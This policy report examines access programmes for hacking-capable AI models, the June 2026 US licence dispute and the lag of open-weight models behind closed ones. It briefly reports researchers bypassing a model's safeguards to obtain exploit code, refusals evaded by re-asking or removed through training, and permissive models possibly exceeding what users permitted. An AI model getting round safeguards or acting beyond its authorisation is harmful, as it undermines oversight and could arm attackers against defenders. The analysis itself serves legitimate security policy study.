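Like Ee and colleagues, OpenAI would reach small hospitals, school districts and water companies through intermediaries, mainly security companies and monitoring firms. TechInformed, a business technology publication, points out that this moves part of the risk to the intermediaries. Monitoring firms control their customers' machines with remote-management software, which criminals also like to use. In one security company's data, abuse of such software accounted for 26 per cent of detections on computers and other devices. A criminal who broke into a monitoring firm that had access to the model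 could gain both a capable hacking tool and a way into the customers' machines.

### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

OpenAI has since made Trusted Access part of Daybreak, its collection of security products and programmes. In June, according to TestingCatalog, it added a programme for partner companies and an open-source repair project called Patch the Planet. On 10 August, in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), it divided access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue lets approved users use OpenAI's general models without the outside filters on security requests. Daybreak Red gives them models OpenAI has trained for security research, starting with GPT-5.5-Cyber and the new GPT-5.6-Cyber.

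OpenAI measured how often each version would carry out advanced requests, such as linking several exploits together or getting round a login.

| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public version | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue makes so little difference because it removes the filters around the model but not the refusals that OpenAI trained into it. OpenAI had to train another version to remove those. Even GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had described as its most permissive version, refused more than 40% of requests, and researchers complained.

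OpenAI wrote the test, and the requests are probably of the kind that GPT-5.6 Sol was trained to refuse. A Blue user who wants code reviewed or a break-in investigated should get much more than 2 per cent of requests answered. But verification alone doesn't give a defender the model's full help. Out of a thousand of these advanced requests, a verified defender would get five more answers than the public, while one admitted to Red would get over 900 more. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report in which some researchers say that Blue's limits leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with the refusals removed.

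One of OpenAI's sample requests shows why it is hard to draw the line elsewhere. The user asks for a complete tool that gets past the password store on a Mac and decrypts the browser's cookies, the small files that can keep someone logged in to a website. Of the four versions in the table, only GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed. A professional tester may need such a tool to show a client what an intruder could take, but a thief could use the same code to enter people's accounts. OpenAI forbids stealing credentials, but using a tool that can steal them may be legitimate or criminal, depending on whose computer it runs on.

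### What an identity check shows

Checking a passport can establish that a real person is behind an account, but not what that person will do with a working exploit.

Verification can make misuse less attractive. If OpenAI closes an anonymous user's account, they can open another, but a verified user would need another identity, and the police might be able to trace them. This should deter people with a career to lose, but it will do less to deter a criminal who pays someone else to apply, or a foreign intelligence officer with a real passport and a respectable job.

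Permission is harder to check than identity. OpenAI could ask a user who wants to test a website to prove that he controls it by placing a code on it. There is no similar test for open-source software, because anyone may download and examine it. If a verified researcher finds a flaw in a widely used library, his requests to the model may look the same whether he plans to report the flaw or sell it.

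An honest applicant can also lose control of his account. Since 1 September OpenAI has required individuals in Daybreak to log in with a hardware security key, a small physical device. A stolen password alone is therefore not enough to log in, but the key doesn't stop a dishonest colleague, or an intruder who has taken over a computer that is already logged in. OpenAI also sees less of what customers do when they use its models through another company's platform, or under an arrangement that keeps no record of their requests. In April it said it might limit permissive models in those settings. A further risk is that models with fewer safeguards may themselves go beyond what their users asked or permitted.

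Monitoring has to make up for what the identity check can't show, and it gets harder as the programme grows. Suppose 10,000 people have verified accounts, 10 of them mean harm, and each month a monitor catches nine of those 10 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other users. It would flag about 109 accounts, roughly 100 of them belonging to honest users. If OpenAI closed them all automatically, it would lose about 11 defenders for each attacker it stopped. Staff could review 109 accounts a month, but with a million users and the same rates, they would have nearly 11,000 to review.

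The figures are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real ones. They illustrate why it may struggle to rely less on manual decisions, as it hopes to. Automation makes admitting people less work, but someone still has to review the mistakes.

### Defenders the check turns away

Posts on OpenAI's user forum suggest that people affected by such mistakes may have trouble correcting them. In a thread titled *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user said that he had passed the identity document check run by Persona, an outside service. A support representative wrote that staff could not override or explain a failed verification, and that the programme did not allow retries or appeals.

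Other users report losing access. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user says he had been approved for more than a month when a fault at OpenAI removed his access in August. By his account, OpenAI confirmed the fault and asked him to verify again, but the system then declared him ineligible and support could not restore his earlier approval. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, another user describes losing access a day after receiving it.

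*Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification* describes a different problem, caused by stricter security, for a user who had been approved since April. His work email address did not qualify for the new login protection, so support suggested a personal account. The one he opened failed verification, although he was the same person doing the same work.

Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm these accounts, and people whose verification went smoothly have little reason to post about it, so a handful of complaints can't show how often the system fails. The support reply is more troubling than any single case, because an applicant who gets no reason and no appeal can't tell whether OpenAI applied the "clear, objective criteria" it promised.

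OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing how many people apply, how many it approves and refuses, how many accounts it later closes for misuse, and how often it reverses a decision. It does not appear to have published any of these numbers. In November it said that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak, a figure no more precise than its April target.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

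OpenAI rates dangerous abilities under internal rules called the Preparedness Framework. It rated both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber High for hacking. The next level, Critical, is for models that could write working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reports that in August OpenAI could not rule out that its next model had these abilities, and paused some of the work on it.

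That model was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI named on 1 September as its first at the Critical level. Two days later, OpenAI began to release it. The public version refuses advanced security requests, and OpenAI limited the full hacking ability to a small group of testers.

On 5 November the company announced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a version of Astra trained to find flaws and develop fixes. It too is rated Critical. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, only selected Daybreak Red customers got it at first, and the rest of Red were to follow over the coming weeks. Early users included security teams at Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco. Anthropic had worked with all three organisations. Palo Alto Networks and Cisco were founding partners of Glasswing, and Mozilla had tested Mythos Preview.

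OpenAI's action plan allows for this, since it calls for stronger vetting as models become more powerful. But the plan's case against choosing a few partners is harder to maintain when OpenAI does so itself, even for a few weeks. The remaining disagreement is about speed. Anthropic took six months to open applications for Mythos. OpenAI's approach has the advantage of checking people in advance, so it could offer GPT-6 Cyber to approved Red customers about two months after Astra's release.

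Defenders outside the top tier also lose more by waiting than before. In May the restricted version was no more capable than the general one, so defenders without it mainly missed some convenience. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber does better than Astra on most security tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. Defenders with only Blue access therefore now have a model that is less capable at security work, as well as less permission. On a test of turning known flaws into exploits, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5 per cent, against 32.1 for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

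Daybreak therefore has several levels. Most companies are supposed to start with Blue. Red requires separate approval and includes GPT-5.6-Cyber, while GPT-6 Cyber has a further requirement, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. By default, requests to GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's programming interface must come from approved networks. OpenAI also checks whether the model's actions are ones the user is authorised to take, and limits requests that could lead to severe damage to essential services. That limit could obstruct a power company that wants to rehearse an attack on its own equipment. OpenAI has formed a partnership with Dragos, a firm that specialises in industrial security.

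Other organisations can buy services from Accenture, IBM, Sophos and other partners, which may use Blue or Red in that work, without passing any check themselves (OpenAI, *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). The partner keeps the access and agrees with the customer on what to test.

OpenAI also promises $1 billion to help state and local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks, charities and open-source maintainers. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, the 3 September announcement, includes training and technical support as well as cheaper access. On the programme's page, OpenAI describes the sum as credits spread over six months, so probably much of it is OpenAI's own product at a price OpenAI sets.

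### What defenders have achieved so far

OpenAI's clearest figures come from Patch the Planet, in which the security firm Trail of Bits checks what the models find and helps to write and test patches before a maintainer sees them. On 1 November OpenAI's *Daybreak* page listed 1,885 findings in 65 open-source projects, 661 patches and 458 patches that maintainers had accepted, or about seven accepted patches per project.

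Anthropic's dashboard the next day showed 629 patches in 680 projects, or just under one per project. The comparison is rough because OpenAI may have chosen projects with more flaws or more staff, and an accepted patch may not yet be in a released version. Still, the large difference suggests that paying experts to prepare the repairs helps. If so, Trail of Bits deserves much of the credit, and identity checks contributed little.

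OpenAI's own staff used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated as high severity, and to develop exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The Linux work cost $1.2 million, or nearly $1,300 per flaw, according to figures that The Vanguard USA attributes to TechCrunch. Reports differ on how many of the flaws have been fixed. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reports that the owners had patched all the flaws OpenAI previewed. International Business Times reports only that OpenAI had sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches, and notes that outsiders have verified little of this.

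OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* summarises evidence that government agencies helped produce. The EU agency ENISA used the models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and all four now have published fixes. In a wider review of 27 projects with models from OpenAI and others, maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95 per cent of them. CERT Polska, Poland's cyber emergency team, found six flaws in the software of MikroTik routers. The manufacturer released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that they stopped attacks it had already seen. This is stronger evidence than a count of patches, because it shows that the fixes stopped real attacks. OpenAI also mentions NATO's use of up to 300 billion tokens a month, but that figure measures only how much NATO staff used the models.

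All of these users are experts whom a narrow programme might well also have chosen. ENISA reportedly got access to Mythos through Glasswing. To support the case for broad access, OpenAI would need results from the thousands of individuals and small firms that Glasswing left out, such as how many flaws they found and how many of those now have a patch. Its published totals don't separate those users from the rest. Codex Security, its tool for scanning code, had helped fix more than 3,000 serious flaws by April, but that total doesn't show who fixed them or whether they needed Trusted Access.

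### Who should write the rules

Garg, Chernow and colleagues at the American telecommunications company Comcast propose a public framework for early access in a paper for Aspen Digital, a policy programme of the Aspen Institute. They worry that a company acting alone will overlook whole sectors whose technology it doesn't know, and will give its chosen customers an advantage over competitors. They base their proposal on coordinated disclosure, which replaced years of disputes between researchers and software companies with predictable rules. A public framework would have to answer five questions.

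| Question | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible? | Individuals and organisations doing authorised work, with separate approval for Red | Individuals and organisations for defensive work, but only organisations for writing exploits |
| What must participants do? | Stay within permitted systems, secure their accounts and accept monitoring | Much the same, with background checks on staff for the most trusted users |
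| How does access grow? | Blue, then Red, then GPT-6 Cyber for selected Red customers before others | Chosen partners first, then applicants in three tiers |
| Who coordinates? | OpenAI, which also wants a government-led centre for sharing threats | Anthropic, with the US government for the highest tier |
| Who defines the rules? | OpenAI | Anthropic |

Both companies have published a fair amount about eligibility and duties. Anthropic is more specific in places, with limits on the number of users and target times for decisions. Neither has given anyone else the power to make or change the rules. Garg and colleagues would involve existing bodies that bring government and industry together, such as the councils that represent each infrastructure sector, and don't think this would need a licensing system.

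Priority would go to organisations whose failure would harm the country or whose technology is especially useful for finding flaws. Comcast would have a strong claim under that rule, but many of the independent researchers OpenAI admits would not. The five questions also don't address what happened to the users on OpenAI's forum, since a framework could satisfy all five and still give a rejected applicant no explanation and nobody to appeal to.

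The comparison with coordinated disclosure is weakest on bargaining power. Researchers could publish a flaw if the software company ignored them, which gave companies a reason to agree to common rules. Defenders have no such threat to make if OpenAI or Anthropic turns them away, so developers are unlikely to give up control of access unless governments or large customers press them to.

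## The US order of June 2026 and access for other countries

Until June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI largely decided for themselves who could use their strongest hacking models. That month the US government began to take part in these decisions, first through a voluntary scheme and, ten days later, by imposing a licence requirement. The requirement led Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline worldwide.

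### The voluntary scheme

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer that joins the scheme can give the government such a model up to 30 days before any other outside partner gets it, and then work with officials to choose those "trusted partners". Joining is voluntary, and the order rules out using the scheme to create mandatory licences for new models.

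This is managed access with the government as a second gatekeeper. The order also includes some promoted access. CISA, the federal civilian cybersecurity agency, had 30 days to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, and the Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. But the order provided no new money. Under its one provision on grants, officials must look for existing funds for people developing AI that detects vulnerabilities, although detection is already the fastest part of remediation.

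An earlier draft of the order gave the government 90 days with each model. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes the cut to 30 days as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation, and notes that the order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, saw a danger in the lack of criteria. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes his warning that the government's role could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict. It had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department had labelled it a supply-chain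 risk.

### From a nationality rule to a worldwide shutdown

| Date | What happened | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models | Anyone | Members of Project Glasswing |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department required a licence for foreign users | None | None |
| 26 June | The department exempted named organisations | None | More than 100 US organisations |
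| 30 June | The department withdrew the requirement | Anyone, from 1 July | The approved US organisations, with other partners still waiting |

Anthropic received the letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. The letter, quoted in NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required the company to get a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to the Mythos or Fable models, wherever that person was. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

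Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for something the Commerce Department's published rules may not cover. Normally, the department publishes rules listing the goods and technologies that need a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, explains that the regulation Lutnick cited covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in particular countries, such as China and Russia. Nobody had used it before to require a licence for all foreigners worldwide.

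A rule based on nationality is very hard to apply to an online service. A software firm in Ohio, for example, might build Fable 5 into the tool its programmers use. Anthropic could see requests from the firm's account, but not which programmer sent each one, and it would have no record that one of them is Canadian. Under export law, giving controlled technology to that programmer in Ohio counts as an export. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* adds that software agents may also send requests on a foreign employee's behalf without anyone choosing to. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it could be sure of obeying the letter that evening only by switching both models off for everyone.

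Two weeks later, the government dropped the nationality test for approved organisations. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick's letter of 26 June allowed organisations named in an annex, and their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5. He could change the list at any time. Nordqvist (2026), in *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model*, notes that the administration had not publicly explained how it chose the organisations.

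Lutnick's legal power to do this is doubtful. Customers who use Fable send text to Anthropic's computers and get text back, while the model stays on those computers. Mayer Brown cites three Commerce Department opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that such remote use of software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing controls did not cover it. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, but the department withdrew the requirement before any court settled the question.

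### The government's concerns and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other hostile countries might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He gave Anthropic no details. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026) mentions a second reported concern, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5.

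A ban on foreign users does little to stop people from bypassing Fable's safeguards or getting into Mythos through an American company's account. A method of bypassing the safeguards is as useful to an American criminal as to a Russian officer, and the company's account has already passed any nationality check. The licence requirement would mainly stop foreigners who sign up under their own names.

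On the evening of the shutdown, Anthropic published *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It described the bypass as little more than asking the model to read some code and repair it, and said that the flaws were minor, already known and could be found by other public models. Anthropic later tested this claim. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models found the same flaws and that every model Anthropic tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the exploit code. If Anthropic is right, the shutdown could not have kept this particular ability from China.

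Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion and ran the tests itself. Its first statement did not mention the exploit code. Its comparison also does not fully answer officials' reasonable question about what else the model might do for someone who had bypassed the safeguards once. Anthropic said that the bypass gave access only to a narrow range of routine work, which it had blocked as a precaution, and that no tester had found a way to unlock the model's hacking ability in general.

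More than 80 security executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Nvidia is a Glasswing partner, so at least some of the signatories had a stake in the outcome. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the safeguards from before and after the dispute and found both versions extraordinarily strong.

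To end the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity. In return, Lutnick withdrew the requirement on 30 June, but he kept the right to restore it if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for restoring it and provided no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

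### What defenders lost in 18 days

The approved US organisations lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, and Glasswing's foreign members lost it for longer. Everyone who used Fable 5 lost access to it for 18 days. Axios reports that the loss "stunted" allies' cyber capabilities, but gives no example of a search for flaws that stopped or a flaw that went unpatched, and nobody appears to have published a count of either.

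The damage was smaller because defenders had had the two models for only three days, so few could have come to depend on them. They could also still use Claude Opus 4.8 and other companies' models. It is less clear whether Glasswing members could return to the older Mythos Preview. Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, but Lutnick's wording covered "the Mythos or Fable models" in general. Glasswing's partners were also finding flaws much faster than they fixed them, so many would still have had plenty to fix if they lost a discovery tool for a fortnight.

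The new classifier caused a longer-lasting problem. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, which take up much of a maintainer's time when repairing a flaw.

The best-known criticism of the shutdown came from Matthew Ferren, a former Defense Department cyber strategist and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, he wrote that the White House had planned to fix as many flaws as possible in the months before adversaries caught up, and that cutting off the models risked wasting that time. He wanted as many defenders as possible to have the models, even if some criminals got access too, because China would eventually have its own version whatever the United States did.

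Ferren put China's best models three to eight months behind America's. By that estimate, 18 days is between 7 and 20 per cent of the head start, which is a serious loss at the upper end. But this counts only the days when access was not permitted. To show that the order wasted time for hardening networks, Ferren would need evidence that defenders would have used those days to install patches, and the record of repairs so far suggests that many would not have. His own recommendations reflect this by asking the government to pay for access where companies won't, help the developers coordinate, and arrange testing of open-source projects and industrial control systems that get too little attention.

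His argument about trust is harder to answer, because that damage didn't end on 30 June. A bank has less reason to build its security work around a model it could lose access to on a Friday evening. Spencer Fane soon advised companies to ask their suppliers for proof that they could switch to another model. The risk is greater for a foreign bank, because its own government has no say in the decision.

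### What other countries obtained

*In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), published by the British think tank Chatham House nine days before the shutdown, listed the governments and international bodies that had access by then. With the additions from Glasswing's expansion, access in early June was roughly as follows.

| Who | What they had | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Mythos Preview | Testing, with published results |
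| European Commission | OpenAI's agreement to give it access, and an offer of Mythos from Anthropic | Not public |
| NATO and the EU agency ENISA | Mythos, reportedly | Membership of Glasswing |
| Financial Stability Board, which watches over the world's financial system | A promised briefing from Anthropic, reportedly | Information only, without the model |
| Organisations in more than 15 countries | Mythos | Anthropic's security requirements |

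These arrangements help defenders to very different degrees. Only those that let an organisation search its own code or systems could directly help it find and repair flaws. A briefing can warn a central bank about a danger, but it can't find a flaw in the bank's software. Britain's institute tested Mythos on simulated networks and told the public what it could do, which helped other countries plan but didn't repair any real networks.

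Chatham House wrote that the rest of the world was shut out, which was broadly true of governments. Most finance ministries and central banks could not test the claims that alarmed them, and would have to rely on American companies both to warn them and to provide the remedy. As a general claim it was too strong even then, because individuals could apply to OpenAI's Trusted Access programme and Anthropic had just announced its expansion.

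The shutdown showed how little the existing arrangements guaranteed. As worded, Lutnick's letter applied equally to the British institute, the European Commission and an unknown person in Moscow. After he withdrew it, Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the US government about restoring Mythos 5 to its international partners. On 2 July, NDTV's *US Lifts Export Ban On Anthropic's Fable 5* described the partners' position as undefined, although no published rule then barred their access. Foreign access eventually returned, and an Indian company now has Mythos 5.2.

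Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, reportedly told other G7 leaders that the ban showed the danger of relying on American models. But Chatham House doubts that any country other than the United States or China will produce the next model of this kind, and it describes two options for the rest. A country can align itself with the United States or China, offering data, energy or favourable treatment in exchange for technology. Or it can coordinate with others in the same position by sharing information about threats, preparing joint emergency teams and negotiating with the companies as a group of valuable customers.

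Chatham House prefers coordination and warned that alignment with the United States would not guarantee access in a crisis. The ban soon confirmed this, since it covered America's closest allies. Coordination would not have kept Mythos running in Brussels or Ottawa either, but it would help a country learn sooner which flaws attackers are using and borrow experts, both of which are useful even without a frontier model.

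### Shared software and national control

In 2017 self-spreading malicious code disrupted hospitals across England and hit more than 200,000 computer systems worldwide, until a young researcher named Marcus Hutchins found a way to stop it. Hutchins, who later warned that 30-day deadlines would exhaust maintainers, is British. Under the rule of June 2026, as a foreign person he would have needed a licence to use the best American tools.

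Software and the attacks on it cross borders, so a country can't keep all the benefits of defensive access for itself, and it can harm itself by trying. When an American company finds and fixes a flaw in Linux, everyone who runs Linux can install the patch, including Chinese ministries. If a volunteer in Germany maintains a library that American hospitals use, a rule that denies him Mythos slows a patch those hospitals need. Ferren gives the example of American bases in Japan, which depend on local power, water and communications, so a weakness in a Japanese utility is also an American military problem.

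National control makes more sense for attacks on a particular target. A complete exploit for a power station's control system is dangerous to the station's owner, and a government has good reason to care which foreign organisations can produce one. This is a reason for setting different rules for different tasks. Developers already do roughly this, with looser checks for reviewing code than for writing exploits. Lutnick's letter did not distinguish between these tasks, so it barred foreign maintainers from checking their own code as well as foreign spies from attacking other people's.

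### The rules that followed

The voluntary scheme was due in early August. On 3 August an official told CBS News that it was complete but gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Five weeks later the White House had still not published it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In mid-October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a "de facto" licensing system and was still asking which models it covered. Conner also asked whether it prevented companies from sharing those models with foreign governments, which is the most important question for allies planning their defences.

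The Commerce Department did publish a rule on remote access to computer chips on 16 November. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know that certain advanced chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that sells large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or some other countries. The rule could make it harder for Chinese companies to train or run strong models, but it doesn't cover who may use Mythos. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also abolished the export category for the weights of advanced models. That category dated from the Biden administration, and the government had already said it would not enforce it.

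Unlike the June order, the chip rule depends on where a customer's company has its headquarters, which a supplier can look up, and sets a numerical threshold for the computing power involved. The public has 60 days to comment on it. The department has no comparable published rule for models, so it would probably need another private letter to restrict one again.

### Companies and governments as gatekeepers

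A developer knows its own model best, because it can monitor how people use the model, test the safeguards every day and spot unusual account activity. It is much less likely to know that a foreign intelligence service has recruited one of its customers, or how a rival's unreleased model would do on the same tests. A government can learn the first from its spies and the second from the NSA's classified test, which could put every company's models on one scale.

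Nobody outside the government can tell whether it used that advantage in June. Six days after the letter, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked for the evidence (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked whether the government had compared Fable with models that remained on sale, and whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that the decision was based on a risk evaluation, not a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). When asked who did the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, which, according to Anthropic, had thought highly of Fable's original safeguards.

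Congress can make officials such as Kessler answer questions and can cut their budget, and a customer can ask a court to overturn their decisions. A small testing firm that Anthropic or OpenAI turns away has none of these remedies. But is-informed letters make officials less accountable. Kessler said the letters don't need the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that a licence application does. The companies that lost access had no hearing beforehand. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies.

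The companies have been somewhat more predictable than the government. Both publish who can apply and what each tier allows, and they have generally widened access over time, although posts on OpenAI's forum show that individual users can still lose it without explanation. The government announced a voluntary scheme and ten days later imposed a licence. According to a person close to Anthropic quoted by Reuters, officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, so cooperating did not protect the company. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the voluntary route. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and called this a short-term step.

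Part of the unpredictability comes from a disagreement inside the administration. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who advises the White House, described one group that wants to spread American AI as widely as possible and another that wants to hold back the strongest models. He belongs to the first and thought it was losing. Allies can't know which group will prevail when the next model comes out.

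Both kinds of gatekeeper also have their own interests. Anthropic and OpenAI sell the models they ration. Ferren expects developers preparing to go public to find it harder to justify giving away expensive access to defenders who can't pay. Amazon, whose researchers set off the events of June, is a Glasswing partner, sells Claude through its cloud service and builds competing models. The government therefore could not treat Amazon's report as the work of a neutral laboratory, though the report may have been entirely proper.

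The administration was in open conflict with Anthropic when it acted, and some observers suspected that its real motive was political. The limits on GPT-5.6 are evidence against this, because OpenAI had much better relations with the White House. However, OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received a threat of prosecution. The NSA has a more permanent conflict of interest. It decides which models count as covered, and the Treasury consults it on the clearinghouse that ranks flaws for repair. But it also breaks into foreign networks, as it did with EternalBlue, so a flaw in a widely used foreign router may be more useful to it unpatched.

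## Open-weight models and the length of the head start

Neither a company nor a government can control who uses a model that anyone can download, and users can train away its refusals. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary scheme doesn't cover such models. The length of the adaptation buffer therefore depends largely on how far the best open-weight models trail the restricted ones.

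### AISI's comparison

In July 2026 AISI published its first estimate of this lag for hacking. The paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, compares two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. It estimates that the two open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from most of 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

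AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks, such as breaking into a website or taking a program apart to see how it works. The tasks range from ones suited to a data analyst who knows little about security to ones that need an expert with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. For each open-weight model, AISI then found the closed model with about the same success rate and counted the months between the two releases. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

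The lag was longer on "The Last Ones", the simulated 32-step break-in. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not led the field in hacking. V4-Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months, outside AISI's headline range. AISI gives these results less weight because it has only a few such simulations. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan.

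AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. A more important limit is that both open-weight models caught up with closed models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how long open-weight models will take to repeat those jumps.

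A few months can make a large difference in ability. AISI estimated in February that the length of the tasks models can do doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model 4 months ahead can do tasks about 1.8 times as long, and one 7 months ahead about 2.8 times as long.

The open-weight models were much cheaper, however. A full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 71 times for the price of one Opus run, although repetition doesn't help with a step the model can't do. Safeguards were little obstacle, as V4-Pro refused tasks only occasionally and AISI got round this by asking again.

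### Other estimates

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures how far open-weight models lag with an index that combines many tests of general ability. Mozilla, which makes Firefox and campaigns for open models, used the length of general tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days it took open-weight models to reach earlier top scores. Lyptus Research has estimated the lag in hacking specifically, and so has Epoch AI, using a cybersecurity version of its index, as *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) explains.

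| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research, 2026 (reported by The Decoder) | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 (reported by Tom's Hardware) | Length of general tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 (reported by Mantell and Stewart) | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
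| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

AISI measured the lag from one release to the next, while Epoch AI seems to have counted back from October. The best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, came out in August and scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4, which came out in March. The lag between those two releases was about five months, so Epoch AI's October figure doesn't mean that open-weight models had fallen further behind since July.

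Open-weight models mostly lag further behind in hacking than in general ability, so the 93 days for the newest model probably understate how long defenders have. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate open-weight models' lag by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's general estimate, four months would become nearly eight. But the analysis warns that private testers may run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions can perform worse than the originals.

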